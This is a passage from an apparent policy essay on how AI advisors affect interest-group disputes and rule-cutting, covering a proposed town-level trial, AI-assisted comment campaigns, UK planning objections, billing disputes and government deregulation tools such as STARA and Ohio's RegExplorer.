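A trial could test Olson's theory more directly in towns. Many towns have similar local rules, such as a limit on the number of taxi licenses, that protect an organized trade but leave everyone else somewhat worse off. Researchers would find towns where the council had agreed to review such a rule, and identify the trade association that defended it and a residents' group that wanted to change it. In each town, they would then randomly give an AI advisor to the association, the residents' group, both or neither.

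Almost anyone can already use a chatbot, so the trial would have to offer something better. Each chosen group might get an AI advisor with access to council records and past decisions, and a few hours of training. The main outcome would be whether the council changed the rule and whether the change was still in force five years later. The two main explanations for why bad rules survive predict different results:

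| Who gets the AI advisor | If residents mainly lack analysis | If residents mainly free-ride |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | Few rules change | Few rules change |
| The association only | Slightly fewer change | Fewer change |
| The residents only | Many more change | About the same number change |
| Both sides | More change, because the association already had experts | Fewer change, because only the association makes full use of it |

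The last row matters most for predicting the effects of AI advisors as they spread, because both sides in most disputes will have one. In the simple lobbying contest, giving both sides the same advantage would leave the outcome unchanged. A clear difference between the first and last rows would show both that this model is wrong and which side benefits.

If councils change 20 percent of such rules when neither side has help, the trial would need about 560 towns, 140 in each of its four groups, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 35 percent. Giving half of the councils their own AI advisor would show whether better-informed officials pay less attention to the louder side. Testing how this changed the effect of the two sides' advisors would take even more towns.

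The researchers should also record how many residents joined and paid, whether new groups appeared, and what each group asked for. If AI helped residents win but their group dissolved a month later, the association could get its rule back at the next review. A residents' group that survived might start asking for privileges of its own.

Some problems would be hard to avoid. A national taxi association could pass on lessons from one town to its members in another, making the comparison less reliable, so the researchers would have to choose trades that organize locally or assign whole regions together. The researchers would also be helping some associations defend rules that hurt the public. Towns could reasonably refuse to take part unless everyone knew about the trial and fair-minded people disagreed about the rule. The AI advisors would be out of date within a year, so the researchers would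 have to upgrade them for everyone at the same time.

A laboratory version would be cheaper and could come first. Three participants might each lose $20 if a rule changed, while thirty others would each gain $3, so the change would cost the small group $60 and be worth $90 to the large one. Everyone could contribute to their side's campaign, and each side's chance of winning would equal its share of the money spent. The researchers would give AI advisors to one side, both or neither, and let the participants talk, make promises and see who had contributed. An afternoon's experiment could show whether AI advice persuades people with $3 at stake to contribute, but not whether they would still be contributing after ten years.

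## Case reports of AI used by interest groups and objectors

Interest groups and residents already use AI in disputes over public rules. These cases show who used the tools, what the tools produced and how officials reacted, but they can't show how the disputes would have ended without AI, because the users weren't chosen at random.

### Twenty thousand emails against a clean-air rule

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. It spent nearly two years developing rules on gas furnaces and water heaters, which emit the nitrogen oxides that form smog. Takemura explains in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that the rules would have set manufacturers a target of 30 percent electric heat pumps by 2027 and 90 percent by 2036. Gas heaters would still have been allowed, with a fee of $50 to $500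 on each gas appliance sold.

The district estimated that the rules would save about 2,500 lives and $25 billion in health costs between 2027 and 2053. The health savings come to about $55 a year for each resident, and higher heater prices might have offset part of that. This was too little to bring most people to a hearing, while a company that sells gas to those homes had far more at stake.

*AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a Los Angeles Times investigation from February 2026 reprinted by Government Technology, reports that more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules came through CiviClick, a company in Washington, D.C., that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Items on the board's agenda usually attract a handful of comments. Matt Klink, the consultant who hired CiviClick, is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company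 of Southern California Gas, which publicly opposed the rules. He did not answer questions about who paid for the campaign.

One of the emails thanked the head of the agency for opposing a rule that his own staff had written, and several came from a single CiviClick address under different people's names. Staff contacted 172 of the listed senders. Five replied, of whom two confirmed their messages and three said they knew nothing about them. Five replies can't show how common forgery was. People whose names were forged had more reason to reply than people who sent real messages, and those who denied sending a message may have forgotten clicking on a link months earlier.

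In June 2025 the board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5 and sent them back to a committee. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the decision. Klink said in a sponsored article that the emails had made "a massive difference", but he was advertising his work. Almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups also opposed the rules, according to Klink, and a federal prosecutor had warned of a legal challenge. About 250 people joined the meeting, many of them worried about the cost of new equipment. Two changed votes would have reversed the result, so either the emails or the threat of a lawsuit could have been decisive.

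It is also uncertain whether AI wrote any of the emails. CiviClick's founder, Chazz Clevinger, denied using AI in this campaign but confirmed that the company offers clients AI tools to personalize messages. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that the district never definitively concluded that the comments were AI-generated. Clevinger said the campaign had contacted more than half a million people. A 4 percent response rate would have produced 20,000 emails, and an ordinary form letter might achieve that. AI would be most useful for making every letter different, so that officials could not recognize them as copies.

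The emails strengthened an existing coalition, whoever wrote them. South Coast AQMD's published list of comment letters shows that the gas company, several heater manufacturers and their trade association had all written by October 2024. Environmental groups had sent a joint letter that February. The list also includes batches of about 850 letters in opposition and two dozen in support, but it does not identify which came from organized campaigns.

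This kind of campaign avoids the free-rider problem. Residents with little at stake only have to agree to an email, because someone else pays to find them and write it. A group with money can therefore buy the appearance of mass support without persuading thousands of people to contribute. Klink said CiviClick had guaranteed its results in advance.

### California's response

A group organized by the Bay Area Council, an established business association, sent similar emails to air regulators around San Francisco through another platform, Speak4. The San Francisco Chronicle found at least ten emails sent in people's names without their consent. Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) announced that 22 state and local officials had asked the attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate both campaigns. The Sierra Club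 had supported the Southern California rules, so it was not neutral. When Takemura reported on the demands for an investigation that spring, prosecutors had not opened one.

GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) reproduces a California law that forbids knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person has contacted a government agency. The law also specifies that AI systems are not members of the public under the state's main laws on records, meetings and rule-making. People may still use AI for their own comments if the volume is "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person". The law passed 74–0 in the Assembly and 37–0 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026), and the governor signed it on September 30, 2026.

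Cities and counties, which have to process the comments, supported the bill. Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed an earlier version. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), they argued that it would make participation harder without doing much about fraud. The committee then proposed adding the ban on impersonation and the right to use AI for one's own comments.

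Those changes met part of the objection. But the bill's author had cited the Southern California emails as an example of AI-generated comments. If Clevinger's denial is true, the new ban would not have covered those emails even if every one was forged, and prosecutors would have had to rely on other laws against fraud. The volume limit may also restrict outsiders the most. A trade association can divide its comments among many employees and members, while a single volunteer who used AI to comment on every permit in a city might exceed what counts as ordinary.

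### AI-written objections to building in Britain

In England, anyone can comment on a planning application, and planning officers have to consider the comments. Hannah and Paul George, a couple from Kent, estimated that they had spent hundreds of hours opposing the conversion of a nearby building into a mosque. They then designed a service called Objector, which analyzes an application and ranks the possible objections by impact, according to Pinsent Masons' *Planning system ‘must keep pace’ with increased AI use*. For £45 it will generate letters, reports, videos and speeches. Critics called this automated nimbyism, because it automates opposition to building near one's own home. Hannah George told the Guardian in 2025 that the aim was to make the planning system fair to people like them.

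*What impact is AI having on planning systems?* (Duck, 2026) gives this defense some support. Developers could always hire consultants, while residents generally could not, and AI has narrowed the gap. Suppose a block of flats would reduce the value of a neighbor's house by £5,000, and a good objection would raise the chance of refusal by 1 percentage point. The objection is then worth £50 to the neighbor, who would pay £45 for it but not the several hundred pounds a consultant might charge. The flats' future tenants also lose if the council refuses permission, but they are unlikely to buy a letter of support.

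Evidence about the volume of AI objections comes mostly from people who have to deal with them. *How AI is slowing down the planning system* (longwall) describes more than 500 emails about one housing scheme in the Midlands, all from the same resident and all apparently AI-generated, including an error-filled 160-page critique of a 35-page transport statement. *Drowning in AI tide* (Peters) reports that an AI-driven campaign produced at least 1,588 objections to a single application in Manchester. An officer spending five minutes on each would need about 130 hours, or more than three working weeks. Duck also cites a developer's claim, without supporting figures, that some schemes attract thousands of long objections at a time.

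There is less evidence of delay. Peters reports that Telford & Wrekin Council received 1,338 freedom of information requests in a year, 6 percent more than before, and that its response rate dipped as the number rose. Merton, in London, had a 7 percent increase. Both rises are modest, and some of the extra requests might have come without AI. Neither figure measures how much longer planning decisions take.

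Long or inaccurate comments may create more work for officers than the same number of short, accurate ones. According to *Guidelines for AI Platforms Generating Planning Representations*, from PAS, an advisory service for councils, some AI-generated comments cite policies or court cases that don't exist, and officers then have to look for them. The guidelines recommend that AI systems keep comments on an application to 800–1,000 words and admit when they can't confirm a policy. They also recommend that AI systems not encourage automated mass submissions, but a company that sells objections has little reason to comply unless its customers care.

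AI can also supply concerns that an objector did not have. One resident accidentally sent a council an entire ChatGPT conversation about a plan for 160 homes. ChatGPT had drafted an objection based on the resident's own worries, and the resident then asked what else could go in. It listed flood risk, heritage and several other points the resident had not mentioned. Council officers ask neighbors for comments partly because neighbors know the place, and they can't tell from a letter like this which points reflect local knowledge. Flooding might still be a real danger there, and a human consultant would probably have raised it too.

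Planning officers are supposed to give a valid point the same weight whether one person makes it or a hundred do. But elected councillors decide some applications, and Duck warns that a large number of objections can sway them even when the arguments are weak or repetitive.

Established businesses can also use AI to write objections under false names. In *Councils need to prepare for objection letters from neighbours that don’t exist*, Murray reports that the chief executive of a property company pleaded guilty to using AI to write objections from invented neighbors to the London nightclub Heaven. The sentence was a conditional discharge and payments of £85 and £26, which would hardly deter a company with a valuable building at stake.

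Among these cases, British planning is where AI comes closest to giving influence to people who had little of it. A resident can now use AI to answer a developer's consultants without joining a group or raising money. But most objectors already live nearby and want the area to stay as it is, so AI could make the planning system fairer to them but slower to allow new homes.

### What councils may do about the letters

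Councils can use AI to read consultation responses written by AI. *Stress testing an AI tool to explore its potential* (MHCLG Digital, 2026) describes a trial in which a tool summarized three consultations in 16 minutes, a task that took 18.5 hours by hand. Faster summaries would reduce the burden on officers, but councillors couldn't learn from them how many residents really cared.

The Planning Inspectorate, which decides appeals, has issued guidance called *Use of artificial intelligence in casework evidence*. It holds everyone responsible for the accuracy of what they submit and asks them to disclose any use of AI. In a recent Wiltshire appeal, an inspector suspected that an objector with no known planning qualifications had used AI to write a document that would have been a major task for an experienced consultant. The inspector wrote that undeclared use would amount to unreasonable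 behavior. This policy discourages careless submissions, but an honest beginner might also decide that objecting is too risky.

A more promising idea is for councils to rely less on whoever chooses to write. Quartermain's *Are we consulting with people?* recommends that they add short, structured surveys designed to represent the whole community. A representative sample would include renters and younger residents who would otherwise never contact a planning office. If AI makes unsolicited letters useless as a guide to opinion and councils turn to surveys instead, practiced objectors could lose influence and the system would become more open. The surveys would still miss future residents who live elsewhere.

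Councils could respond with identity checks, word limits and strict deadlines. Each has a reasonable purpose, but experienced groups would find them easier to handle than first-time objectors would.

### Who writes with AI

These disputes came to public attention because something looked suspicious, so they can't show how common AI-written advocacy is. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang, Codreanu and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much of the text in complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau AI wrote or heavily edited. It is hard to tell whether AI wrote any one complaint, so the estimate covers the whole collection and is based on the frequency of words that language models use more often than people do.

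By late 2024 the share was about 18 percent in the complaints and about 24 percent in corporate press releases, so companies were using AI at least as much as their customers. But AI use in the complaints was slightly higher in areas where people had less formal education. New technology usually spreads faster among more educated people, so this pattern suggests that AI was helping some people who would have found a formal complaint difficult to write.

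Unlike political lobbying, a consumer complaint isn't hindered by free-riding, because the person who files it keeps any refund. Widespread use of AI in these complaints is therefore evidence that individuals are getting help with their own problems, not that large, scattered groups have begun to organize.

Researchers could apply the same method to comments on proposed rules and to lobbying documents, separating companies, trade associations, charities and individuals. They would need to update the list of telltale words as models change. They would also need to find out who paid for each campaign, since CiviClick's emails would otherwise appear to come from 20,000 separate residents.

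### Hospitals and insurers with AI on both sides

American hospitals and insurers are using AI against each other in disputes over medical bills. Hospital software reads a patient's record, suggests billing codes that the notes can support and drafts an appeal if the insurer refuses to pay. The insurer's software checks for unsupported codes and for treatment the policy may not cover. These disputes differ from the simplest lobbying contest because one side may automate first and patients can lose care while the dispute continues.

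A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9 percent in 2020 to 22.7 percent in 2022, while the company was automating its reviews. The figures cover its plans in Medicare Advantage, the private version of the public insurance program for older people. The timing is suspicious but does not prove that automation caused the increase, because the company could also have adopted a stricter policy and told its human reviewers to apply it.

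Medicare Advantage insurers refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023, according to a January 2025 report by the health research organization KFF. Patients and doctors appealed fewer than 12 percent of the refusals but won more than 80 percent of those appeals at least in part. People probably appeal when they have a strong case, so additional appeals would succeed less often. Even so, if AI help doubled the number of appeals and only half of the additional ones succeeded, insurers would have to reverse nearly 190,000 more refusals a year.

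Insurers could respond by reforming the rules that produce bad refusals. They could also use AI to reject appeals faster and ask for more documents. Reform becomes more attractive if an insurer has to pay for every appeal it loses.

Arbitration over surprise medical bills shows how quickly disputes can multiply when filing pays. The US government expected about 17,000 cases a year under a system it opened in 2022. Doctors, hospitals and insurers started almost 1.5 million in 2024, and the doctors and hospitals won most of the decisions. AI did not start the surge, because cases already far exceeded the forecast in 2022, before generative AI was in common use. But if AI made the paperwork cheaper, doctors and hospitals would have even more reason to file.

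Billing software strengthens hospitals and insurers, two groups that were already well organized. Each hospital or insurer gains enough from its own claims to pay for the software without forming a new coalition. Patients gain influence only if they can get independent help. An appeal written by the hospital's AI may help the patient when the patient and hospital both want the insurer to pay, but not when the patient thinks the hospital has charged too much.

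### Professional rules that require a person

Several professions have sought laws that keep a human in charge of work AI could do. In 2024, California passed one sponsored by the California Medical Association, which represents doctors. Since January 2025, insurers there can use AI to help with reviews, but only a doctor or another qualified health professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary.

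The law requires a human to make any decision to refuse payment for treatment. This protects patients from automated refusals that overlook something unusual about their case, and it benefits doctors, who lose income when insurers refuse to pay. The rule is fairly narrow, since insurers can still let software approve routine requests, so it does not preserve jobs for people whose only task is to approve them. Its value to patients depends on whether the human reviewer studies the record.

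In August 2025, Illinois banned companies from providing therapy through AI, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed therapists can still use AI for administrative work. The Illinois branch of the National Association of Social Workers, whose members benefit from less competition, supported the law. There is also a strong safety argument for it, because a chatbot can agree with a dangerous belief or mishandle a suicidal patient. But the ban hurts people who can't find or afford a therapist, some of whom might have done well with a carefully tested system.

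The Teamsters union has had less success with trucks. California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a trained person aboard heavy self-driving vehicles. The union lobbied for the bills and said the requirement would prevent crashes. It would also have kept drivers employed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both bills.

British surveyors and planning lawyers have so far mostly asked for checks and disclosure. Duck tells surveyors to have a qualified professional verify every citation and technical figure in documents that carry their name. By June 2026 a barrister's tracker had recorded more than 66 confirmed or suspected cases in which AI had invented legal citations in British proceedings. Such errors are a good reason to have someone check a document, but that person does not always have to be a chartered surveyor.

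Lawyers at Pinsent Masons have proposed that councils accept objections only if they come with a declaration about AI use. This could help officers decide which claims to verify. The rule would be fairer if it also applied to developers, since Duck notes that they use AI to help draft planning statements. Otherwise, it would impose a disclosure requirement on new participants that established ones don't face.

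The Illinois law is the closest of these to the compulsory stamp that Molden imagined for tax returns, because it reserves a whole service for licensed people. Legislators could give such laws an expiry date and fund independent trials in the meantime, which would make the laws less likely to outlast their safety purpose. If the trials showed that a system was as safe as a licensed professional for some patients, the profession would have to argue for keeping the ban, without reformers having to campaign to repeal it.

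## Records of AI used to cut rules, delays and management layers

Some governments have used AI to search their own laws for rules to remove. Officials then had to decide what to do with the AI's list of candidates, so the records show both what the AI found and where the cuts stopped.

### San Francisco's mandatory reports

San Francisco's municipal codes and the resolutions of its legislature, the Board of Supervisors, contain about 16 million words. City Attorney David Chiu wanted a list of every written report they require a department to produce. His office worked with Stanford University's Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab), whose Statutory Research Assistant (STARA) is an AI system for searching legal codes. STARA splits a code into separate provisions and attaches the definitions and cross-references needed to understand each one (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues,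 2025, *Cleaning Up Policy Sludge*). A language model then checks whether each provision fits the user's description. A keyword search would miss reporting requirements with unusual wording.

STARA seems to do this accurately. In tests on federal law described in *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026), it missed almost nothing, gave few false positives and found hundreds of provisions absent from the best lists compiled by people. The tests covered one legal code at a time, which is all a city needs.

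In San Francisco it found 528 required reports. The number had more than doubled since 2000, while the city's workforce had grown by about 10 percent. The city could change 488 of the requirements by ordinary legislation, according to *City Attorney introduces legislation to modernize municipal code with technology* (San Francisco City Attorney's Office, 2025). Chiu's lawyers asked departments which reports still served a purpose, then proposed deleting 140 and modifying 34. One of the 140 was a report every two years on sidewalk newspaper racks, which the city no longer had.

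Chiu said the city would probably never have attempted this without STARA, because the code was too long. So the effort of finding obsolete rules had kept some of them in place, as we would expect from Shulman's argument. But the supervisors took more than a year to pass the ordinance after Chiu introduced it in June 2025.

By June 2026 the ordinance was 362 pages long. The board's clerk, Angela Calvillo, told a committee that the official summary left out some of the changes, and that she and a colleague sometimes couldn't tell what the text changed. Mission Local (2026) reported that Supervisor Myrna Melgar used Anthropic's Claude to understand the ordinance. She agreed with most of the changes but found some she thought deserved scrutiny. The board postponed its vote by two weeks. Calvillo also said she would start sending overly complex bills back to be split into smaller ones, San Francisco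 Public Press reported. The project to remove procedures may therefore have led to a new one, though it helps legislators know what they are voting on.

The San Francisco Board of Supervisors approved the ordinance 7 to 4 on July 14 and gave it final passage a week later. Before the first vote, the supervisors restored several reports, including one on sexual harassment complaints against city employees. The board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) show that they also removed changes to reporting under the city's project labor agreement, which covers construction unions. The unions may have asked for this, but the minutes record no reason. The supervisors also removed the section on equal pay reports, because an earlier ordinance had already abolished them. Public Press put the number of reports eliminated at about 140, which matches the original proposal and may not reflect the late changes.

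### Whose burden, whose information

The most disputed change reduced the city controller's audits of how departments use surveillance technology, such as police cameras, from once a year to once every five years. At least 22 city units use such technology. The previous audit criticized the exemptions that law enforcement agencies could claim and noted that no city body was formally responsible for monitoring the technology. Lee Hepner, a lawyer who helped write the original ordinance, told San Francisco Public Press that within five years departments could legally erase the relevant data and the deadline for lawsuits could pass.

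Unlike the newspaper-rack report, this audit had not become obsolete. The city bears its cost, while much of its benefit goes to residents who want to know whether the police are following the law. Asking departments which reports to keep is a sensible way to find useless ones, since staff know which reports nobody requests, but it is a poor way to judge reports meant to expose those departments. Supervisor Shamann Walton objected that everyone except the public had been given a chance to comment.

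The consultation left 64 percent of the amendable reports unchanged, including those on the spending of bond money, so departments did not simply get to drop whatever they disliked. But in an official count, making the surveillance audit less frequent and removing an obsolete report on newspaper racks would both appear as the same kind of success, even though only the audit change makes an incumbent harder to challenge.

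### Commissions with defenders

San Francisco also used STARA to list its public commissions, many of which advise or oversee city departments. Voters had passed a measure in November 2024 creating a task force to recommend which ones to abolish or merge. A civil grand jury had found that the city had no central list of them. STARA found all 111 commissions that officials knew about, plus 33 more.

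The Commission Streamlining Task Force counted 152 commissions, of which only 115 were active. It recommended abolishing or merging more than 40 percent of the total. Unlike the newspaper-rack report, many of the active commissions had people who stood to lose from the changes. Dozens of commissioners came to a hearing in March 2026 to oppose them, according to Local News Matters (2026). Paul Chignell, a legal defense administrator for the police officers' union, opposed letting the police chief discipline officers without going through the Police Commission. He said the current system gave officers due process and kept civilians in control.

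Board President Rafael Mandelman, who sponsored the ordinance on reports, was unwilling to take on this fight, saying, "I don't think we're going to touch many of the live wires." The supervisors then wrote a milder measure, Proposition A, and voted 9–2 to put it on the November 2026 ballot. *San Francisco Proposition A* (2026), a voter guide from GrowSF, a group that supported the measure, compares it with the task force's plan. The task force would have cut the number of bodies protected by the city charter from 55 to 24, while Proposition A would cut it to 38. Of the 17 bodies leaving the charter, 9 would continue under ordinary city law, which supervisors can change without a public vote. The abolished bodies would include a commission overseeing a department that no longer exists.

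STARA worked well in both projects. The reports ordinance kept most of its original proposals, while the commissions plan lost much of its substance once the people affected organized. We would expect this if contested rules survive because people with a stake in them defend them, and obsolete rules survive because people don't know about them. The comparison is imperfect because changing the charter requires a public vote and abolishing a report doesn't.

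Some defenders had good reasons. *Protect San Francisco’s Open Government During Board and Commission Reform*, a petition against the task force's plan, objected that 26 bodies would lose their power over hiring and firing department heads, and that members of 24 could be removed without cause. Those changes would have strengthened the mayor. Whether this counts as reversing sclerosis depends on whether a commission had been checking a department or just slowing it down, which can't be determined by searching the legal code.

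Finding the commissions was also a small part of the work. Surani and colleagues say attorneys might have spent days compiling a list by hand, but GrowSF reports that the task force took about 5,900 hours, or roughly three years of full-time work for one person.

### Ohio's two million words

Ohio began earlier, in 2020, and on a larger scale. The office of Lieutenant Governor Jon Husted used RegExplorer, a text-analysis tool from the consulting firm Deloitte, on an administrative code of about 17.4 million words. The state budgeted up to $1.2 million for the project, according to the Galion Inquirer. Staff uploaded the regulations, used the tool to find outdated and duplicate sections (Axios, *Ohio uses AI to eliminate unnecessary words in state administrative code*, 2024), and then reviewed the results (WOSU, 2020).

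In January 2023 the governor's administration proposed removing a third of the code, according to WYSO's *Proposal would eliminate one-third of Ohio's code for rules and regulations* (2023). By the end of that year, Husted's office credited the AI-aided review with removing 2.2 million words, or about 13 percent. In December 2024 the Foundation for American Innovation's *Ohio Is Using AI to Cut Red Tape. DOGE Should, Too* (2024) said that Ohio was on track to remove 5 million words by mid-2025. That forecast was optimistic, since more than half of those words had yet to be removed: Husted described the code that same month as about 15 million words long in Statehouse News Bureau's *Artificial intelligence axing outdated terms in Ohio regulatory code* (2024).

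Much of the text was probably obsolete. Husted's examples included references to telegraphs and cassette tapes, and The Ohio Star reported his plan to drop 240 lottery regulations for games that people in the state could no longer play. Removing these helps anyone who has to read the code, but it doesn't reduce any lottery contractor's income.

Ohio agencies also had a strong reason, unrelated to AI, to cut rules. A 2022 law required them to reduce their regulatory restrictions by 30 percent within three years, and any agency that missed the deadline must remove at least two restrictions for each one it adds. The easiest rules to delete were those nobody would defend.

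Agencies also had a reason to cheat. The law counted restrictions by words such as "shall" and "must", so an agency could reduce its total by rewording a rule without removing the obligation. The budget bill that legislators passed in 2025 would have barred agencies from claiming such changes as reductions, according to an analysis by the Ohio Legislative Service Commission. It would also have defined a restriction as any part of a rule that requires or prohibits an action, whatever its wording. An AI advisor could check each deletion against this better definition, but it could just as easily help an agency reword 500 obligations to avoid the counted words.

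### Virginia and the federal government

Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, ordered an AI review of all state regulations in July 2025. The system, from the start-up Vulcan Technologies, was to look for rules that contradicted state law, duplicated one another or used needlessly complicated language. Agencies would decide what to do with the results. When Youngkin announced the review, his office said agencies had already streamlined 26.8 percent of their regulatory requirements and cut 47.9 percent of the words in their guidance documents. Staff had made those changes before the AI review by working through the rules themselves, under a target Youngkin set in 2022. He left office in January 2026, and a successor from the other party took over the agencies that had to act on the review's findings.

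The most ambitious plan came from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting office that President Trump created in January 2025. That July, The Washington Post reported on an internal DOGE presentation about an AI tool that compared regulations with the laws behind them and marked the regulations that no law required. DOGE estimated that 100,000 of about 200,000 federal rules could be eliminated, and set a goal of eliminating half of all rules by January 2026. At the housing department, the tool had already produced decisions on more than 1,000 sections of regulation in under two weeks. An employee there told the newspaper that the tool sometimes misread the law. The White House said that it had not approved any single plan.

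The White House counted 646 deregulatory actions of all kinds, by whatever method agencies chose them, in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. That is far below 100,000, though the two numbers aren't directly comparable because one action can remove many rules. In November 2025, two months before the target date, the government's personnel director told Reuters that DOGE no longer existed as a central body.

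Deciding that a rule could go is a small part of repealing it. A federal agency normally has to publish a proposal, read the comments, answer the important ones and defend its reasons in court. In 1983, in a case brought by the insurer State Farm, the Supreme Court ruled that the Reagan administration had not adequately explained its repeal of a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts. Insurers were an organized group that benefited from the rule, because they paid less when fewer people were hurt, but the rule also saved lives. An AI tool that lists 100,000 rules to drop without giving good reasons for each leaves the slowest part of the work undone. A better AI advisor could help agencies write the explanations, but it could also help opponents write the objections.

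### Why deleted words are a poor measure

A state could delete 2 million words of rules, including hundreds of pages on discontinued lottery games, and still keep a one-sentence limit on taxi licenses that protects the taxi trade. It could also replace the text of its building code with an instruction to follow a published model code, which would make the law much shorter without changing what builders have to do.

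Counts of flagged rules have a similar weakness, because a tool that marks every regulation not strictly required by statute will mark a food safety standard along with a rule that stops new hairdressers from entering the trade. To show that a protected interest lost something, an analyst would have to identify who got money or power from the rule and check whether they had less afterward. For a licensing rule, this might mean tracking prices and the number of new license holders for a few years. Opposition is a useful early sign of such a loss. If nobody objects to any of a thousand deletions, the rules probably had no effect anymore or their defenders haven't noticed yet.

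By this standard, the commissions are the best example, because commissioners and a police union official clearly thought they would lose something. The defenders also won much of what they wanted.

### British tools for planning records and consultations

British officials have built AI tools to cut delays rather than rules. One of them, Extract, was built by the government's AI team and the housing ministry to turn old planning documents, including scanned maps and handwritten notes, into digital records. The government announced in June 2025 that, in tests, Extract took about three minutes to process a record that would take a planning officer one to two hours. This should save a lot of tedious work, but councils only need to digitize each old record once, and it won't speed up an application that is waiting for a highway engineer's opinion or a vote by councillors.

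Consult, an AI tool, sorts responses to public consultations by theme. The Scottish government first used it on a consultation about regulating cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers, and the British government reported that the themes it assigned were nearly identical to those chosen by officials. It later sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. The government estimated that officials spend 75,000 days a year analyzing consultations, which costs about £20 million.

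These accuracy tests compared the tool with people doing the same sorting, which is the right comparison for a summary, but they don't show whether ministers decided sooner. If a ministry takes nine months to publish its decision and spends two of them on analysis, Consult could save at most two months, and a minister can still postpone an awkward choice. The tool may matter more as a defense against AI-written objections, which could otherwise make the analysis take much longer.

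### Office assistants and the time they save

The British government also gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for email, documents and meetings, for three months in late 2024. They said it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, which, if accurate, added up to the working time of nearly 1,200 people. But nobody measured the savings directly, and people are poor at estimating how much time they have saved.

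The Department for Business and Trade studied its own 1,000 Copilot licenses more closely over the same months and found no evidence that the time saved had made the department more productive. In timed tasks, staff with Copilot summarized reports faster and better than staff without it, but analyzed spreadsheet data more slowly and less accurately. These were 2024 models, and current ones are far better at spreadsheets, so the spreadsheet result is a poor guide to what an assistant can do now. Some staff used the time they saved for other work or training, and some went for a lunchtime walk. It is still unclear how staff would use the time saved by newer models.

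In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked Danish surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations to official records of pay and hours. AI users saved about 3 percent of their working time. More than 80 percent of them spent the saved time on other tasks, and fewer than 10 percent took more breaks. Their pay and recorded hours hardly changed. AI also created work for some people, such as teachers who now had to check whether pupils had used it for their homework.

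In a randomized trial with more than 6,000 workers at dozens of large companies, Eleanor Dillon and colleagues found that access to Copilot reduced time spent on email but had no clear effect on time spent in meetings. Employees can change how they handle their own email, but shortening a weekly meeting takes agreement from everyone who attends. Changing most of what makes an organization rigid also takes other people's agreement. Saving 20,000 officials half an hour a day doesn't remove an approval step unless someone has the authority and a reason to redesign the process.

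### Management layers in companies

The number of people who report to each manager, called the span of control, largely determines how many management layers a company needs. A company with 1,000 front-line workers needs about 201 managers in four layers if each manager supervises six people, but only 111 in three layers if each supervises ten. If AI takes over scheduling, progress reports and routine questions, each manager could supervise more people and the company could remove a layer.

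Managers have been supervising more people. In Gallup's surveys of US workers, the average manager's number of direct reports rose from 10.9 in 2024 to 12.1 in 2025. Among small businesses using Gusto's payroll service, the number of workers per manager rose from about three in 2019 to nearly six in 2025, but more than half of that period came before ChatGPT. US job postings for middle managers peaked in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT appeared, and had fallen 42 percent by the end of 2024, according to the analytics company Revelio Labs. Companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, and higher interest rates then gave them a reason to cut back, so none of these trends shows that AI removed a layer of management.

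*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), by Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger, uses résumés and job postings from 285,000 US firms to compare those that adopted generative AI with those that didn't. It counts a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for people to integrate generative AI into its work. From early 2023, junior employment at adopters fell relative to other firms, mainly because adopters hired fewer juniors, while senior employment kept growing. AI may not be the cause, since firms that already planned to need fewer juniors may have been more likely to adopt it. If the pattern continues, companies will have fewer junior employees for each senior one, which would make them top-heavy instead of flat.

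Tania Babina and colleagues found nearly the opposite for an earlier generation of AI. Between 2010 and 2018, US firms that invested more in AI shifted toward junior employees and away from middle and senior managers. Older machine-learning systems mostly made predictions, which may have replaced some of managers' judgment, whereas generative AI can write the drafts and code that companies used to give to junior employees. AI's effect on hierarchy may therefore change with each generation of systems.

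Company announcements are less reliable. Amazon told its divisions in 2024 to raise the ratio of ordinary staff to managers by at least 15 percent, and in October 2025 announced that it would cut about 14,000 office jobs. The memo announcing the cuts mentioned both AI and the need for fewer layers. Two days later, chief executive Andy Jassy told investors that the cuts were not really driven by AI yet, and blamed a culture that had grown too many layers. A company may mention AI because investors like to hear that it is using the technology well, and because a new technology is easier to blame than past overhiring.

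### Who asked for the tool and who could refuse

| Case | Who commissioned the tool | Who could overrule it | Outside pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco reports | City attorney | Departments and supervisors | Budget deficits, but no deadline | Ordinance passed, with some reports restored |
| San Francisco commissions | City attorney, to assist a task force | Task force, supervisors and voters | A measure passed by voters | Milder cuts sent to the ballot |
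| Ohio | Lieutenant governor | Agencies | A 30 percent target set by law | 2.2 million words gone by the end of 2023 |
| Virginia | Governor | Agencies | The governor's own target | Large cuts reported before the AI review began |
| US federal rules | DOGE | Agencies and courts | A target of half of all rules | 646 actions of all kinds in a year |

In every case, someone already in charge commissioned the tool, which fits the finding from city governments that whoever controls computing largely decides its effect. The tools gave these leaders better lists, but the results depended on who could refuse the proposed changes. Departments in San Francisco were relieved of duties they found burdensome, while commissioners and police officers kept much of the power that the task force would have taken from them.

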